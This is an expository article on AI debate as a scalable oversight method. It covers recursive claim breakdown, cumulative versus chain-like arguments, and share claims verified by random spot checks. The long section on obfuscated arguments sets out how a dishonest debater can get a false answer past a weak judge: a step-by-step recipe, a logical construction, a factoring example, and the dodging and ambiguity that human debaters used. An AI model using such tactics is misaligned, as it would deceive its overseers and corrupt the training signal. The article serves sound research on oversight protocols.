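# Probabilistic claims and random spot checks for cumulative cases in AI debate

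## Debate by breaking claims down, and why cumulative cases fit it badly

AI debate is a method for supervising AI systems on questions too hard for a person to judge directly. Two AI systems, the debaters, argue over an answer in front of a weaker judge, usually a human and sometimes a smaller model that predicts what a human would decide. The judge names a winner, and developers use the verdict as the reward for training both debaters. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018).

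In most versions of AI debate, the debaters break a claim into parts until they reach one that the judge can check. This works well for step-by-step arguments, such as a mathematical proof or the trace of a computer program. It is a poor fit for conclusions that people base on many pieces of evidence, none of them decisive, such as the conclusion that a drug works or that a manuscript is a forgery. Some later protocols try to handle such conclusions by having the debaters attach probabilities to the parts of an argument, or claim only that a certain share of the items on a list are correct. The judge then examines parts or items chosen at random.

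### The basic protocol

The rules that Irving and colleagues set out are short.

1. Both debaters see a question.
2. Each states an answer.
3. They take turns making brief statements, up to a limit.
4. The judge reads the exchange and decides who said the most useful true things.
5. The game is zero-sum, so whatever one debater gains the other loses.

The stock example, which also appears in OpenAI's 2018 blog post *AI safety via debate*, is a question about where to go on vacation. Alice proposes Alaska. Bob proposes Bali, which is warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate stops when one side can think of nothing more to say that would change the judge's mind. It does not stop when the judge feels sure, because a judge who had never heard of expedited passports would have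 felt sure of Alaska after Alice's objection.

All this assumes that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Irving and colleagues state this assumption outright and treat it as an empirical question, to be settled separately for each setting. OpenAI listed several ways the method could still fall short. Judges may be too biased, or unable to decide even the simplest disputed fact. Training is not guaranteed to find the best play. Debaters also use more computation than a system that just answers, so people might choose a less safe method that needs less.

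Recursion lets a weak judge supervise a strong debater. A debater supports a claim with several subclaims, the opponent picks one to dispute, and the debate continues on that one alone, which the first debater breaks down in turn. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a pull request, a proposed change to software. One AI writes the change and the other reviews it. The reviewer claims that a certain function returns a wrong value on a certain input. The coder traces the function through on that input. The reviewer disputes one step of the trace, a call to a library, and says the library doesn't behave that way. The coder cites the documentation, and the reviewer replies that the production system runs a different version. The judge then only has to look up a version number.

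Debate can save the judge a great deal of checking. If each claim has q subclaims (the width) and the breakdown goes d levels deep (the depth), there are q to the power d claims at the bottom. With twenty subclaims and three levels, that makes 8,000, of which the judge checks one. Irving and colleagues compare this to Go, where the best opening move depends on the whole tree of possible games, but one game between two strong players is evidence about which move is best, and a novice can count the score at the end.

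### What the payoffs have to achieve

Debates take place during training, and afterwards the system can simply state its answer. A protocol should therefore be judged by the behaviour it rewards on average, and an occasional wrong verdict does little harm. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) states the condition for success in terms of expected payoff. The first debater's payoff is the probability that the verifier (the rules plus the judge) accepts its claim, and the second debater's payoff is one minus that probability. The protocol works if the debater arguing for the correct answer can always secure the larger payoff. The reward gap is the difference between the payoffs for honest and dishonest play. Training has to detect this gap despite the noise of individual debates, so a gap of a fraction of a percent may be of little use in practice.

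Brown-Cohen and colleagues define the goal in terms of equilibria, which are pairs of strategies where neither debater can gain by changing strategy alone. A protocol succeeds if, in every equilibrium, the first debater correctly answers almost all questions of the kind that come up in training.

To prove anything of this sort, theorists need a stand-in for the judge. They use an oracle: a black box that takes a question and returns yes or no in a single step. In Brown-Cohen and colleagues' setting, a program that consults the oracle corresponds to a set of written instructions, and each consultation corresponds to a human making a judgement on one particular question. A statement then counts as provable in time T if there is a proof of length at most T that such a program can verify in T steps. A person checking the proof unaided would have to carry out every step and make every judgement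 along the way. The point of debate is to reach the same verdict with few consultations. (The idealisation is a strong one. An oracle never tires, never contradicts itself, and never answers "probably".)

Two guarantees matter, and their names come from the theory of interactive proofs. The prover is the debater who puts the claim forward and breaks it down.

- **Completeness** means that an honest prover can win, whatever the opponent does.
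- **Soundness** means that a dishonest prover gains nothing on average against an honest opponent.

A debate needs both soundness, meaning that the judge rejects false claims, and completeness, meaning that the judge accepts true ones, because a judge could achieve either alone by rejecting or accepting everything. The original theory secured both by assuming that the debaters have unlimited computing power. A judge who can only check a written-out answer quickly is limited to the class of problems called NP. Under the theory's assumption, the same judge can use a debate to settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. Irving and colleagues call this an analogy and don't expect machine learning to get that far. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider the assumption of unlimited power too strong, since an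 honest debater may know that an argument contains a flaw and still be unable to find it.

### Chains and cables

A conjunctive argument fails if any one of its steps fails. For example, if a library call in the trace of a function returns a different value from the one assumed, the traced result no longer follows, even if every other step is correct. Formal work on debate builds on arguments like this. Brown-Cohen and colleagues represent a verification as a transcript, the sequence of bits that a program writes as it runs, and a single wrong bit makes the transcript wrong.

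In a cumulative case, many items support the conclusion together, so the case survives the loss of some. For the same pull request, Brown-Cohen and colleagues imagine a coder who offers a broad set of tests instead of a trace. The reviewer may doubt that any single test shows much, but together the tests may still make it likely that the code behaves as it should.

The contrast predates computing. In *Some Consequences of Four Incapacities* (1868), Charles Sanders Peirce wrote that philosophers' reasoning should form a cable, whose fibres can be very slender if they are numerous and closely connected, rather than a chain, which is no stronger than its weakest link. John Henry Newman argued in *An Essay in Aid of a Grammar of Assent* (1870) that people become certain of concrete matters by accumulating probabilities that are too fine and too numerous to set out as a series of syllogisms.

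A sharper dispute followed in twentieth-century philosophy of religion. Antony Flew, in *God and Philosophy* (1966), objected to the habit of keeping failed proofs of God's existence and offering the collection as evidence. He said that if one leaky bucket won't hold water, ten won't either. Basil Mitchell, in *The Justification of Religious Belief* (1973), defended the cumulative case as the ordinary way historians and literary critics argue, and thought that weighing one took judgement and could not be reduced to a calculation. Richard Swinburne, in *The Existence of God* (1979), used Bayes's theorem to calculate the weight of such a case. He replied to Flew that leaky buckets will hold water if they are jammed together so that the holes in one lie against the sound parts of the next.

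Measuring support with numbers resolves part of this disagreement. The likelihood ratio of an item of evidence is how many times more probable that item is if the conclusion is true than if it is false. An invalid proof has a ratio of 1, and ten ratios of 1 multiply to 1, so Flew was right that invalid proofs don't add up. Ratios slightly above 1 multiply to a larger ratio, so Swinburne was right that weak evidence does. This leaves open whether a given item's ratio is above 1, and whether multiplication captures how the items bear on each other. Mitchell's doubt concerns the second question, and so in a way does Swinburne's picture, in which the leaky buckets hold water because of how they fit together.

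### Twenty weak items

Suppose a claim starts out improbable, at odds of 1 to 100, and twenty items of evidence speak for it, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.5. Suppose too that the items are independent, in the sense that once you know whether the claim is true, learning one item tells you nothing about the others. (Real evidence often has shared sources and breaks this assumption.) The odds then multiply:

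$$\frac{1}{100} \times 1.5^{20} \approx 33$$

Twenty weak pieces of evidence have made an unlikely claim about 97% likely. If some turn out to be worthless, their likelihood ratios drop to 1.

| Items lost | Odds for the claim | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33 : 1 | 97% |
| 1 | 22 : 1 | 96% |
| 5 | 4.4 : 1 | 81% |
| 10 | 0.6 : 1 | 37% |

The case stays above even odds after losing eight items and falls below after losing a ninth. If an item turns out to be equally strong evidence for the opposite conclusion, the odds fall as much as if two items had been lost, here to 15:1.

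A chain of twenty independent steps, each 97% likely to be right, holds with probability 0.97 to the power 20, or 54%. The cable is much more trustworthy than this chain, even though each step in the chain is close to certain and a single item from the cable raises the probability of the claim only from 1.0% to 1.5%.

### Deciding a cumulative case on one item

How a debate over the twenty items would go depends on how the judge handles a dispute over one of them. abramdemski (2020) asked about this kind of dispute in *How should AI debate be judged?*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, a discussion site for researchers. Paul Christiano, who co-wrote the original proposal, replied with the rules OpenAI was using at the end of 2019. Under those rules, if debaters arguing about X come to disagree about Y, they start a shorter debate about Y, and the judge decides on that debate alone, disregarding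 the disagreement about X.

Letting one item decide the debate is fine for a chain, but with the twenty items the verdict then has little to do with how strong the case is. If the opponent picks out the one mistaken item and the judge agrees that it is mistaken, the prover loses the entire debate, even though the claim's probability has only fallen from 97% to 96%. If the judge instead examines an item and finds it sound, the prover wins the entire debate, even though that item alone raises the claim's probability to only 1.5%.

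The second verdict can be defended on the grounds that the opponent presumably chose the weakest item on the list, so if that item holds, the rest probably do too. Recursion depends on this inference, which is a good one when opponents can recognise the weak item. But it supports the claim that *all* the items hold, which is stronger than the prover needed and which an honest prover usually can't promise.

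The notation of Irving and colleagues shows where the demand comes from. A debate of two moves asks whether

$$\exists x\, \forall y.\ H(q, x, y)$$

that is, whether for the question q there is some argument x such that the judge H says yes whatever reply y the opponent makes. Let x be a list of subclaims, and let y be the opponent's choice of one of them for the judge to check. "Whatever reply" then means "whichever subclaim", and with best play on both sides the prover wins only if every subclaim holds. So an opponent who may choose the deciding item turns any list into a conjunction, whether or not the prover meant it as one.

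Suppose each item in an honest list of twenty has a 97% chance of surviving the judge's scrutiny, independently of the others. At least fifteen survive in all but about one debate in 50,000, and fifteen are enough for odds of 4.4:1. But against an opponent who can spot a bad item, the honest prover wins only when all twenty survive, which happens 54% of the time. Trimming the list to twelve items, the fewest that get past even odds, raises this only to 69%.

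The training signal also suffers. If an honest prover makes one mistake among the twenty items and a dishonest prover makes up ten, an able opponent beats both every time, so both get the same reward. Soundness holds but completeness fails, and a system in training learns that well-supported conclusions are not worth defending unless the support is flawless. If the prover chose the item for the judge to check, soundness would fail instead, because both provers would point to a correct item and win.

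One possible repair is to let the debaters return to X after they finish with Y. Christiano mentioned in the same answer that OpenAI's newer rules did this, allowing new arguments and eventually penalizing a debater whose claim about X had been untenable. The prover could then say that X survives the loss of Y. Another repair is to add a linking subclaim that the opponent can attack, such as "these twenty items together make the conclusion probable". Christiano advised judges to assume that any unchallenged statement could have been defended in the time remaining, so a judge could grant the items and consider only the link. With either repair, the judge still has to weigh the whole list. That is possible with twenty items of equal strength, but recursion was supposed to spare the judge from weighing two thousand items of unequal strength.

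### The case for conservation of energy

Commenters on a research summary by Shah, Farquhar and Dragan (2024), *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind*, discussed how debate would handle a real cumulative case. A commenter called bhauth described an inventor with a box that supposedly produces electricity forever. You know that perpetual motion is impossible, but you have to convince your boss, who doesn't know the physics and has just watched the box produce a little electricity. Rohin Shah, who co-wrote the summary, replied by breaking the argument into three claims: energy is never created or destroyed, electricity is a form of energy, and the box contains no infinite source of energy. Together these rule out infinite electricity.

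So far this is a chain, and the ordinary protocol suits it. If the box did contain an infinite source, the argument would be finished. Shah expected the trouble to lie with the first premise, and he went on to break that one down as well:

- physicists have tested the principle many times;
- in those tests, confirming evidence outweighs disconfirming evidence;
- scientists overwhelmingly agree on it;
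- there are good theoretical reasons for it (he added that he was assuming this);
- given all that, very high confidence is reasonable.

His procedure was to find out which of these the inventor disputes, sample one of those, continue with only that one, and repeat. He thought it quite plausible that this would soon reach something concrete.

It might, but the second breakdown is a cumulative case. The scientific consensus could be weaker than Shah supposed and the other claims would still make a strong case, yet if the debate samples the consensus claim, the verdict depends on that claim alone. If it samples "tested many times", the boss can confirm the claim from textbooks but learn very little about whether the theory is true, since many false theories have also been tested many times.

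The subclaim "Confirming evidence outweighs disconfirming" causes a different difficulty because it is about a total. The natural way to break it down is into a list of experiments. The inventor then picks the oddest one, an old measurement in which a calorimeter showed more heat than it should have, and the boss agrees that it looks like disconfirming evidence. But the word "outweighs" already allows for a few such results, so even a correct judgment about this concrete experiment barely changes how likely the subclaim is to be true.

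Two of bhauth's objections apply here, though he made them about other things. One was that the first premise isn't strictly correct, because of E = mc². He is right that it needs rewording so that mass counts as energy. The rewording makes no difference to the box, but a judge who rules on the literal wording of one subclaim would rule for the inventor. He raised the other when Shah suggested penalising debaters who contradict themselves under cross-examination. Anyone who wants to use debate on cumulative cases has to answer the questions he asked then, which were whether sub-arguments are all worth the same, whether several can be combined at a lower weight, and what happens when several depend on a single further argument.

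The two also disagreed about whether the boss could follow such a debate without the concept of energy. Shah didn't expect gaps between judge and debaters so large that the judge couldn't grasp the debaters' concepts even with unlimited time and explanation, and he thought developers should keep the gaps small. bhauth thought gaps that large are already common between people. If bhauth is right, the problem affects debates about chains too, so it isn't a specific objection to using debate for cumulative cases.

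### Three forms of cumulative support

"The items support the conclusion together" can mean several things, and they differ in how much a list of separate items can capture.

With a **threshold on a count**, the conclusion holds if at least k of the n items hold, no matter which ones. Debate can already handle an exact count, as Irving and colleagues show with prime numbers. Alice states how many primes there are below some huge number, and how many are in each half of that range. If her total is false, her count for at least one half is also false, and Bob identifies a half with a false count. Alice splits that half again, and so on down to a single number, which the judge tests. For 1,024 laboratory experiments, this would take ten rounds.

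The method requires every figure to be exact. A prover who claims 971 confirming experiments when the true figure is 970 loses to an able opponent as surely as one who is off by 500. This is fine for counting primes, since nobody disputes which numbers are prime, but it doesn't work for experiments that two competent judges might classify differently. Claiming "at least 900" gives the prover some margin for error in the total. But the prover must then divide that margin among smaller and smaller ranges, and eventually say whether one particular experiment confirms the theory. Someone who knows that about 95% of the experiments confirm it, but not which ones fail, can't do that reliably.

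**A weighted sum.** Here items have different strengths, and the conclusion holds if the strengths of the surviving items add up to enough:

$$\sum_i w_i x_i \ge \theta$$

where x is 1 for an item that holds and 0 for one that doesn't, w is the item's weight, and θ is the threshold. Independent evidence behaves this way if the weights are the logarithms of the likelihood ratios. In the worked example every weight is ln 1.5, about 0.405, and reaching even odds takes ln 100, about 4.6, which is why twelve items suffice and eleven don't. With equal weights the sum amounts to a count.

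With unequal weights, a count can mislead badly. Nineteen items with a ratio of 1.1 and one with a ratio of 544 also turn 1:100 into 33:1. Without the strong item, the odds are 0.06:1, although 95% of the list still stands. A list can represent a case like this only if it includes the weights, and then the judge has to check those too. The judge can often look up whether an experiment took place as reported, but it is usually much harder to say whether its result favours the theory by a factor of 1.5 or 1.1.

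Some items of evidence matter only in combination. Suppose two anonymous letters both have a slightly raised "e", a defect found in one typewriter in a hundred, and the question is whether they came from the same machine. Each letter's raised "e" is equally probable whether or not they did, so on its own it has a likelihood ratio of 1. But the probability that both letters show the defect is 1 in 100 if they share a typewriter and 1 in 10,000 if they don't, so the pair has a ratio of 100. A list that enters the two letters separately gives 1 × 1 = 1 and misses this evidence.

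The prover can get around this by entering the match as an item of its own, "both letters show the same rare defect". This is reasonable for two letters, but it doesn't scale, since twenty items form 190 pairs and more than a million larger groups. Overlapping entries are also no longer independent, so their weights don't simply add. A list of separate items can represent a threshold on a count, and it can represent a weighted sum if the weights are included and the items are independent. When items provide support only in combination, the list can represent that support only if the prover has noticed the combination and written it down.

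## Obfuscated arguments: flaws that exist but cannot be found

Recursion depends on the opponent knowing which subclaim is false. An opponent who knows only that one of them is false has to guess, and a wrong guess takes the debate down a branch where every claim is true. A dishonest debater can exploit this with an obfuscated argument, which both debaters know is flawed though neither can locate the flaw. Researchers at OpenAI encountered such arguments in debates between people in 2019 and 2020.

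### Debates about physics

In these experiments people stood in for AI systems. Two debaters who knew physics argued over a physics problem in front of a judge who didn't. One debater was honest and defended the correct answer, and the other defended a clearly worse one. Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, in *Writeup*, a report from early 2020, settled on problems from the book *Thinking Physics*, which take careful thought but little mathematics. One of them asks whether the water level falls, stays the same or rises when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts. (It stays the same.)

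The team wanted judges to pick the correct answer more than 90% of the time, with at most ten minutes per debate. They were looking for rules that give honesty a clear and systematic advantage, which is a harder goal than showing that debate gives judges a statistically significant edge.

Finding suitable judges took some work. Workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, tended to rush. Smart and motivated judges who spent about an hour on a debate still didn't decide reliably. Workers from Positly, a similar service, were often inattentive or reasoned poorly, so the team wrote a screening test. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, December 2020) explains that judges had to answer all five critical reasoning questions correctly and miss at least one problem on a physics quiz much easier than the debates. The second requirement kept out people who might have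 solved the debate problems unaided.

The dishonest debaters found one way after another to win, and the team changed the rules each time. In free-form debates they dodged questions, so the team made each debater state two to four short claims, let the opponent object, and continued the debate on a single objection. Then they relied on ambiguity. "The iceberg" would mean the ice together with its air bubble in one claim and the ice alone in another, whichever was easier to defend. The team answered this with cross-examination, in which a debater questions a copy of the opponent saved at the moment of the ambiguous statement. The copy doesn't know which claim the debate went on to examine, so it can't tailor its answer. (When the debaters are people, a teammate who has seen only the earlier part of the debate plays the copy.)

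Obfuscated arguments remained a problem after all of these changes. Barnes came across an early one while playing both sides of a debate about two pipes that squirt water. She was confident that without friction both would squirt equally far, since otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. But under Bernoulli's principle, pressure is lower where a fluid flows faster, and applying this suggested that one pipe had higher pressure and would squirt further. As the honest debater, she was fairly sure that this argument was wrong but couldn't say where the mistake was.

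A judge who compared the two cases as wholes might well have preferred the one about perpetual motion. The team wanted the verdict to depend on one very small claim instead, because they expected this to keep working in fields the judge doesn't understand, where weighing two large arguments against each other probably wouldn't.

### The conditions

Barnes and Christiano define obfuscated arguments side by side with the honest arguments that they could not tell them apart from.

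| | Obfuscated argument | Honest argument that resembles it |
|---|---|---|
| What both debaters know | The conclusion is wrong | The conclusion is right |
| Effect of flaws | A few flawed steps make it invalid | A few flawed steps would make it invalid |
| Size | Too large for a simple search to turn up a flaw | Too large for a random search to turn up a flaw, if there were one |
| What the opponent can say | Any given step has a small chance of being wrong | There are enough flaws to sink it, somewhere |

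They also require that the honest debater be unable to convince the judge that the opponent could point to a flaw if one existed. This may be because the claim is false, because the honest debater doesn't know whether it is true, or because the honest debater knows it from long experience with similar problems, which is hard to pass on to a judge.

The judge then sees much the same thing in both cases. One debater says a step is certain, and the other says it is almost certain. Every step the judge checks in the honest argument turns out to be correct, as does almost every step in the obfuscated one. A judge who trusts any argument in which nobody can show a flaw will accept obfuscated arguments, so soundness fails. But if the judge distrusts long arguments because of a vague doubt, honest ones will be rejected too, and completeness fails.

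### How to construct one

Barnes and Christiano give a recipe that works whether or not the debater's answer is true.

1. Pick a subclaim that is probably true if your answer is right, and about 50% likely to be true if your answer is wrong.
2. Make sure it is substantial enough that, if it is false and the judge assumes it anyway, you can use it to support your answer.
3. Make sure it sounds like something an honest debater would say.
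4. Argue that the subclaim is true and that it implies your answer.
5. Defend each of these in the same way, and repeat.

After enough rounds, either the debate has reached a true claim, or you have collected so many false assumptions that a false claim is easy to defend.

Suppose a billing program produced a wrong total last month and nobody has found the bug. A coder who insists the total is right can claim that the program billed the first half of the customers correctly, and also the second half. The reviewer knows at least one of these claims is false. If the error affects a single customer, each claim is equally likely to be the false one, and the coder can split either of them again.

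Formal logic gives a cleaner version. There, "P implies Q" (written P ⇒ Q) is false only when P is true and Q is false. Let F be the false claim that the dishonest debater wants to establish, and let A be some proposition that both debaters consider 50% likely. The dishonest debater argues:

- (1) A
- (2) A ⇒ F

Claims (1) and (2) together imply F, so the opponent can't attack the inference. Since F is false, exactly one of the two claims is false. It is (2) if A is true and (1) if A is false, but neither debater knows which.

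To defend (1) and (2), the dishonest debater picks two more propositions, B and C, each also 50% likely and independent of the rest:

- (1.1) B ⇒ A
- (1.2) (B ⇒ A) ⇒ A
- (2.1) C ⇒ (A ⇒ F)
- (2.2) (C ⇒ (A ⇒ F)) ⇒ (A ⇒ F)

Again, the first pair implies (1) and the second pair implies (2). Suppose A is true. (1.1) and (1.2) are then both true, because an implication that ends in a true statement is always true. But A ⇒ F is false. If C is true, (2.1) leads from a true statement to a false one, so it is false. If C is false, (2.1) is true, but (2.2) leads from a true statement to a false one. Similarly, when A is false, one member of the first pair is false, and which one depends on whether B is true.

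| A | The proposition that decides | False leaf | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | C is true | (2.1) | 1/4 |
| true | C is false | (2.2) | 1/4 |
| false | B is true | (1.1) | 1/4 |
| false | B is false | (1.2) | 1/4 |

So exactly one of the four leaves (the claims at the bottom of the breakdown) is false, and each is equally likely to be false. At every further level, splitting a true claim gives two true claims, and splitting a false claim gives one true and one false, with a new coin flip deciding which. After ten levels there are 1,024 leaves, each 99.9% likely to be true, but the argument as a whole is certainly wrong.

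An honest debater who picks a branch at each level therefore reaches the false leaf about once in a thousand debates. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) likewise describes the opponent as unable to do better than guess at random.

### Factors and counts

The logic example would look odd to a judge, because B has nothing to do with A. Barnes and Christiano also describe an example with a more natural subject. RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number that a security company published as a challenge, without its factors. The debate is about whether it has any smaller prime factors. It does, and the honest debater can show this without finding them, by running a test that distinguishes prime from composite numbers. The two parts of the argument are that a certain lemma is true and that the lemma implies the test always identifies composite numbers correctly.

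The dishonest debater picks a number X and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above X. They choose X so that the two claims seem about equally likely. The honest debater can reply only that at least one of the claims must be false. Knowing which would mean knowing roughly where a factor lies, and anyone who could reliably tell could factor the number by repeating the question for different values of X. The dishonest debater can then give the same reply to the proof of the test, saying that one of its two parts is wrong but that they don't know which.

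Repeatedly halving the range narrows it to a single number in about a thousand rounds (a composite number always has a prime factor no larger than its square root, which has about half as many digits). The judge can quickly test the remaining number, and it will almost certainly not be a factor.

Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would defeat debate, because the honest debater could probably convince the judge that checking the proof of a primality test is far easier than factoring a huge number. Failing to find a mistake in the proof would then be good evidence that it has none, while failing to find a factor would show very little. They worry about arguments where no such difference is visible, and point out that mathematicians have believed some incorrect proofs for years.

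The debate about counting primes can go wrong in the same way if the debaters can't count every range exactly. Barnes and colleagues consider debaters who happen to know the correct total but can count only short ranges exactly and have to estimate longer ones. The dishonest debater overstates the total slightly, estimates the count for each half, and spreads the excess evenly between them. The honest debater has only similar estimates and can't tell which half to dispute. The excess in each part shrinks with every split, so by the time a range is short enough to count, the claimed figure is usually exactly right.

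Suppose there are 1,024 such short ranges. If the dishonest debater overstates the total by 8, about eight ranges have a wrong count, and an opponent who picks halves at random reaches one of them less than 1% of the time. If the total is off by 512 and the errors are spread one to a range, the opponent reaches a wrong count half the time. The opponent knows equally little in both cases, but the larger lie is much easier to catch because it requires errors in many more ranges.

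### How good is the evidence?

Barnes and Christiano published three dishonest argument trees, for problems about an iceberg, a train on a circular track and a ball on a string. They saw no easy way to find the flaw in any of them except to check every claim. At the early branches, it was unclear even which half of the tree contained the mistake. As far as they could tell, someone could build a tree like this for every physics question they had been studying.

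Barnes and Christiano also drew partial trees for honest arguments to see whether these looked any different. One had around thirty claims with less than half of it expanded. The largest disagreement over any of its leaves was between probabilities of about 100% and 96%. The judge would often have to be at least 99% confident in a statement about physics to side with the honest debater there, and Barnes and Christiano thought this was probably unreasonable. Doubts of this size matter in a conjunctive argument, because thirty independent steps at 96% each give a conclusion that is only 29% likely.

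The other honest tree had more than twenty claims and had reached a leaf in only one branch. Its author noticed that the honest debater would probably lose if the judge examined one of the claims, and would have to rebuild that part of the argument. Honest arguments can also contain steps that hold up badly under scrutiny, even when the conclusion is right.

This evidence shows that obfuscated arguments exist for some real questions, but not how often they win. When a commenter asked whether other experts had tried to find the flaws in the published trees, the reply was that nobody had tested this systematically. Barnes told Filan (2021) in a podcast interview that the team hadn't "robustly experimentally shown" that a debater can produce such arguments. They had come up with a number of them, looked them over, and concluded that someone who practised could get good at it.

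Brown-Cohen and colleagues go further, writing that obfuscation "emerged naturally" in this work, which they take to suggest that training may well drift towards it in some settings. "Naturally" slightly overstates this, since the debaters were people looking for ways to win with a false answer. But training also rewards whatever wins, and an AI system might be better at obfuscation than a physicist is. The human experiments give a reason to expect the problem in AI training, but they don't measure it there.

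### Two proposed remedies

The same commenter suggested that the honest debater start a debate about the argument itself and try to show that it is the suspicious kind. The reply called this the obvious next step. But experts often can't spell out their suspicion. Someone who has solved many physics problems may feel that one approach will get messy and another will be clean, without being able to tell a judge why. Barnes told Filan that in mechanics she might find an argument fishy because arguments about energy are usually simpler than arguments about forces, but that in quantum physics she would have no idea what a reasonable line of argument looks like. The dishonest debater only needs the argument to seem fine to the judge, even if it looks strange to every expert.

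General warning signs don't help much either. Honest arguments often differ from the reasoning that led the debater to a belief, just as obfuscated ones do, because an expert who took a shortcut by intuition has to justify the shortcut or argue without it. The honest trees were also long and conjunctive, as obfuscated arguments are.

Another commenter proposed making both debaters write out their whole argument in advance, in language the judge can follow. Each could then quote short passages from the other's text. If the honest debater quoted an unsupported statement, the opponent would have to produce the sentences that support it. According to the reply, this works and is close to how debate would probably run in practice. But the proposal limits debate to arguments the debaters have time to write down in full.

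*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* later took this route and gave up recursion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider this a serious sacrifice, because the coder in the pull-request example would have to document how and why every piece of the code works, thoroughly enough to answer any plausible objection in advance. Their own protocol keeps recursion and has the opponent assign probabilities to the subclaims instead of choosing one to attack.

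The knowledge that makes experts useful is the hardest to write down in full. Barnes and Christiano think that an expert can justifiably be 90% confident on many questions without being able to write out, in reasonable time, an argument that a layperson could check and that justifies the same confidence. The expert has concepts that make the reasoning compact, and trusts those concepts because they have worked before.

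### Short or robust

Barnes and Christiano had hoped that debaters could show that an enormous argument was sound by exploring a small part of it, but they came to think this was too optimistic. If neither debater can be relied on to find a flaw, choosing where to look is no better than choosing at random, so people should trust only arguments for which a random search would be enough. Barnes and Christiano name two kinds, one small enough that the debaters could find a single flaw if it existed, and one "robust enough that it is correct unless it has many flaws".

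This is a large step down in computational complexity. In the original theory, debate could solve problems in PSPACE, and cross-examination extended its reach further. With debaters of realistic power, Barnes and Christiano expect debate to reach only the class MA, which is roughly NP with a checker who may also flip coins. The debater has to be able to write out the proof. They also believe that many important decisions have no supporting argument that is short or robust enough.

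The second condition describes a good cumulative case fairly well. In the earlier twenty-item example, the conclusion stays above even odds until nine items turn out to be worthless. A prover who wants to pass off such a case when its items don't support the conclusion therefore needs at least nine bad items, and a judge who picks one item at random will pick a bad one at least 45% of the time. That figure stays the same for two thousand items if the same proportion has to fail. In a conjunctive argument, by contrast, every added step makes a single flaw harder to find.

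The ordinary protocol treats a cumulative case unfairly when opponents can find a bad item. When they can't, a cumulative case is the only kind of large argument that a judge can still test, provided the verdict allows for some items to fail.

Debate cannot verify some knowledge that has this robust form. An AI system may rely on a rule of thumb because it worked on most of its millions of training examples, which together form a cumulative case for the rule. Barnes told Filan that, in principle, the system could claim a success rate for each half of the data, and the opponent could dispute whichever rate is wrong. But a trained system keeps the rule without the record of how it performed on each example, so neither debater has the true rates.

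A case can also be robust to the loss of a few items while the argument for each item is fragile. Suppose that each of the twenty items is too complicated for the judge to check directly, and rests on a chain of 1,024 steps that fails if any step is false. A dishonest prover can ruin nine items with nine false steps out of 20,480. A judge who checks one step at random has about a 1 in 2,300 chance of finding a false one, although nearly half the items are worthless. Counting items gives protection only if the judge can check a whole item, or if the argument for each item is itself short or robust.

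## Claiming that a share of the evidence holds up, with random spot checks

If a conclusion would still hold without some of its supporting items, the prover doesn't have to promise that every item is sound. The prover can instead make a share claim, for example that at least 90% of a list of 1,000 items hold up. The judge then checks a few items chosen at random, as an auditor samples invoices. A list full of false items is unlikely to pass.

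### The scheme

The full rules could run as follows.

1. The prover writes down the list and says what share of it must hold for the conclusion to follow, say anything above 75%.
2. The prover claims a larger share, say 90%. The margin leaves room for honest mistakes.
3. The judge sets the number of draws and the number of failures to allow.
4. Chance draws the items.
5. The judge examines each drawn item. If an item is too complicated for that, the debaters debate it.
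6. The prover wins if no more items fail than the judge allowed.

No published debate protocol seems to have exactly these rules. The closest is in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026). In its example, an AI agent, Alice, has done some social science research and claims that a statistical assumption in it is justified. The judge would accept this if a majority of the published papers on the subject were correct and supported the assumption. Alice claims that two thirds of the papers meet both conditions, and names them. A second AI, Bob, picks one of the named papers at random, and the debate continues on that paper.

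Bob doesn't need to know where Alice lied. If the majority is really against her, at least a sixth of all the papers (two thirds minus a half) fail to support her although she named them. Each draw therefore catches a lie with a probability of at least

$$\frac{1/6}{2/3} = \frac{1}{4}$$

and eleven draws catch one 96% of the time. If Alice had claimed 50 papers out of 99, a single false one would have overturned the majority, and Bob would have had to check all fifty. Li and colleagues therefore let Bob object that a claim is too sensitive to individual papers. If he is right, Alice loses on the spot.

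Alice has to name the papers that support her, which is harder than only claiming that a certain share of them do. To guarantee that an honest Alice wins, Li and colleagues assume that she can answer every subclaim correctly. Knowing the overall share isn't enough for that, and neither is being very reliable. If 97% of the papers Alice names support her, she still loses 28% of the time over eleven draws, because she loses if even one paper fails. Rules 3 and 6 address this by allowing some failures. They come from acceptance sampling, which factories use to decide whether to accept a batch of parts.

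Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, use spot checks without an opponent. One of their examples is an AI system that writes a legal contract too long for a lawyer to read just to produce one training label. They consider a computation that consults human judgement many times, and call it robust if the result stays the same when a small fraction of the answers change. If the computation is robust, a single prover can convince a checker who verifies only a few of the answers. They think robustness is a natural requirement, because people make mistakes and a result that flips when a few judgements change doesn't mean much.

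### Why the list comes first and nobody picks the items

A prover who could fill in the list after the draw would always pass. If the judge drew number 417, the prover would list the best experiment in the field as number 417.

If the list is short, the prover can hand it over before the items are drawn. For very long lists, Chen and colleagues have the prover send a Merkle hash, a short fingerprint calculated from the whole list. Later the prover reveals only the drawn items, and the checker can confirm that each was in that position when the prover sent the fingerprint. If the list is too long even for the prover to write out, cross-examination may be a rough substitute. The judge can, for example, ask a copy of the prover what item 417 is. Barnes and Christiano point out that a dishonest debater must then either commit to every detail in advance or risk inconsistent answers.

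The prover also has to specify what each item means before the draw. "The drug worked in this trial" could mean that patients lived longer or that a blood marker improved, and a prover who can decide later will pick whichever is true.

The same goes for the number of draws. Suppose only 75% of the items hold, and the prover may stop as soon as the running score reaches 90%. The first item drawn will hold three times out of four, and the prover can then stop with a perfect score.

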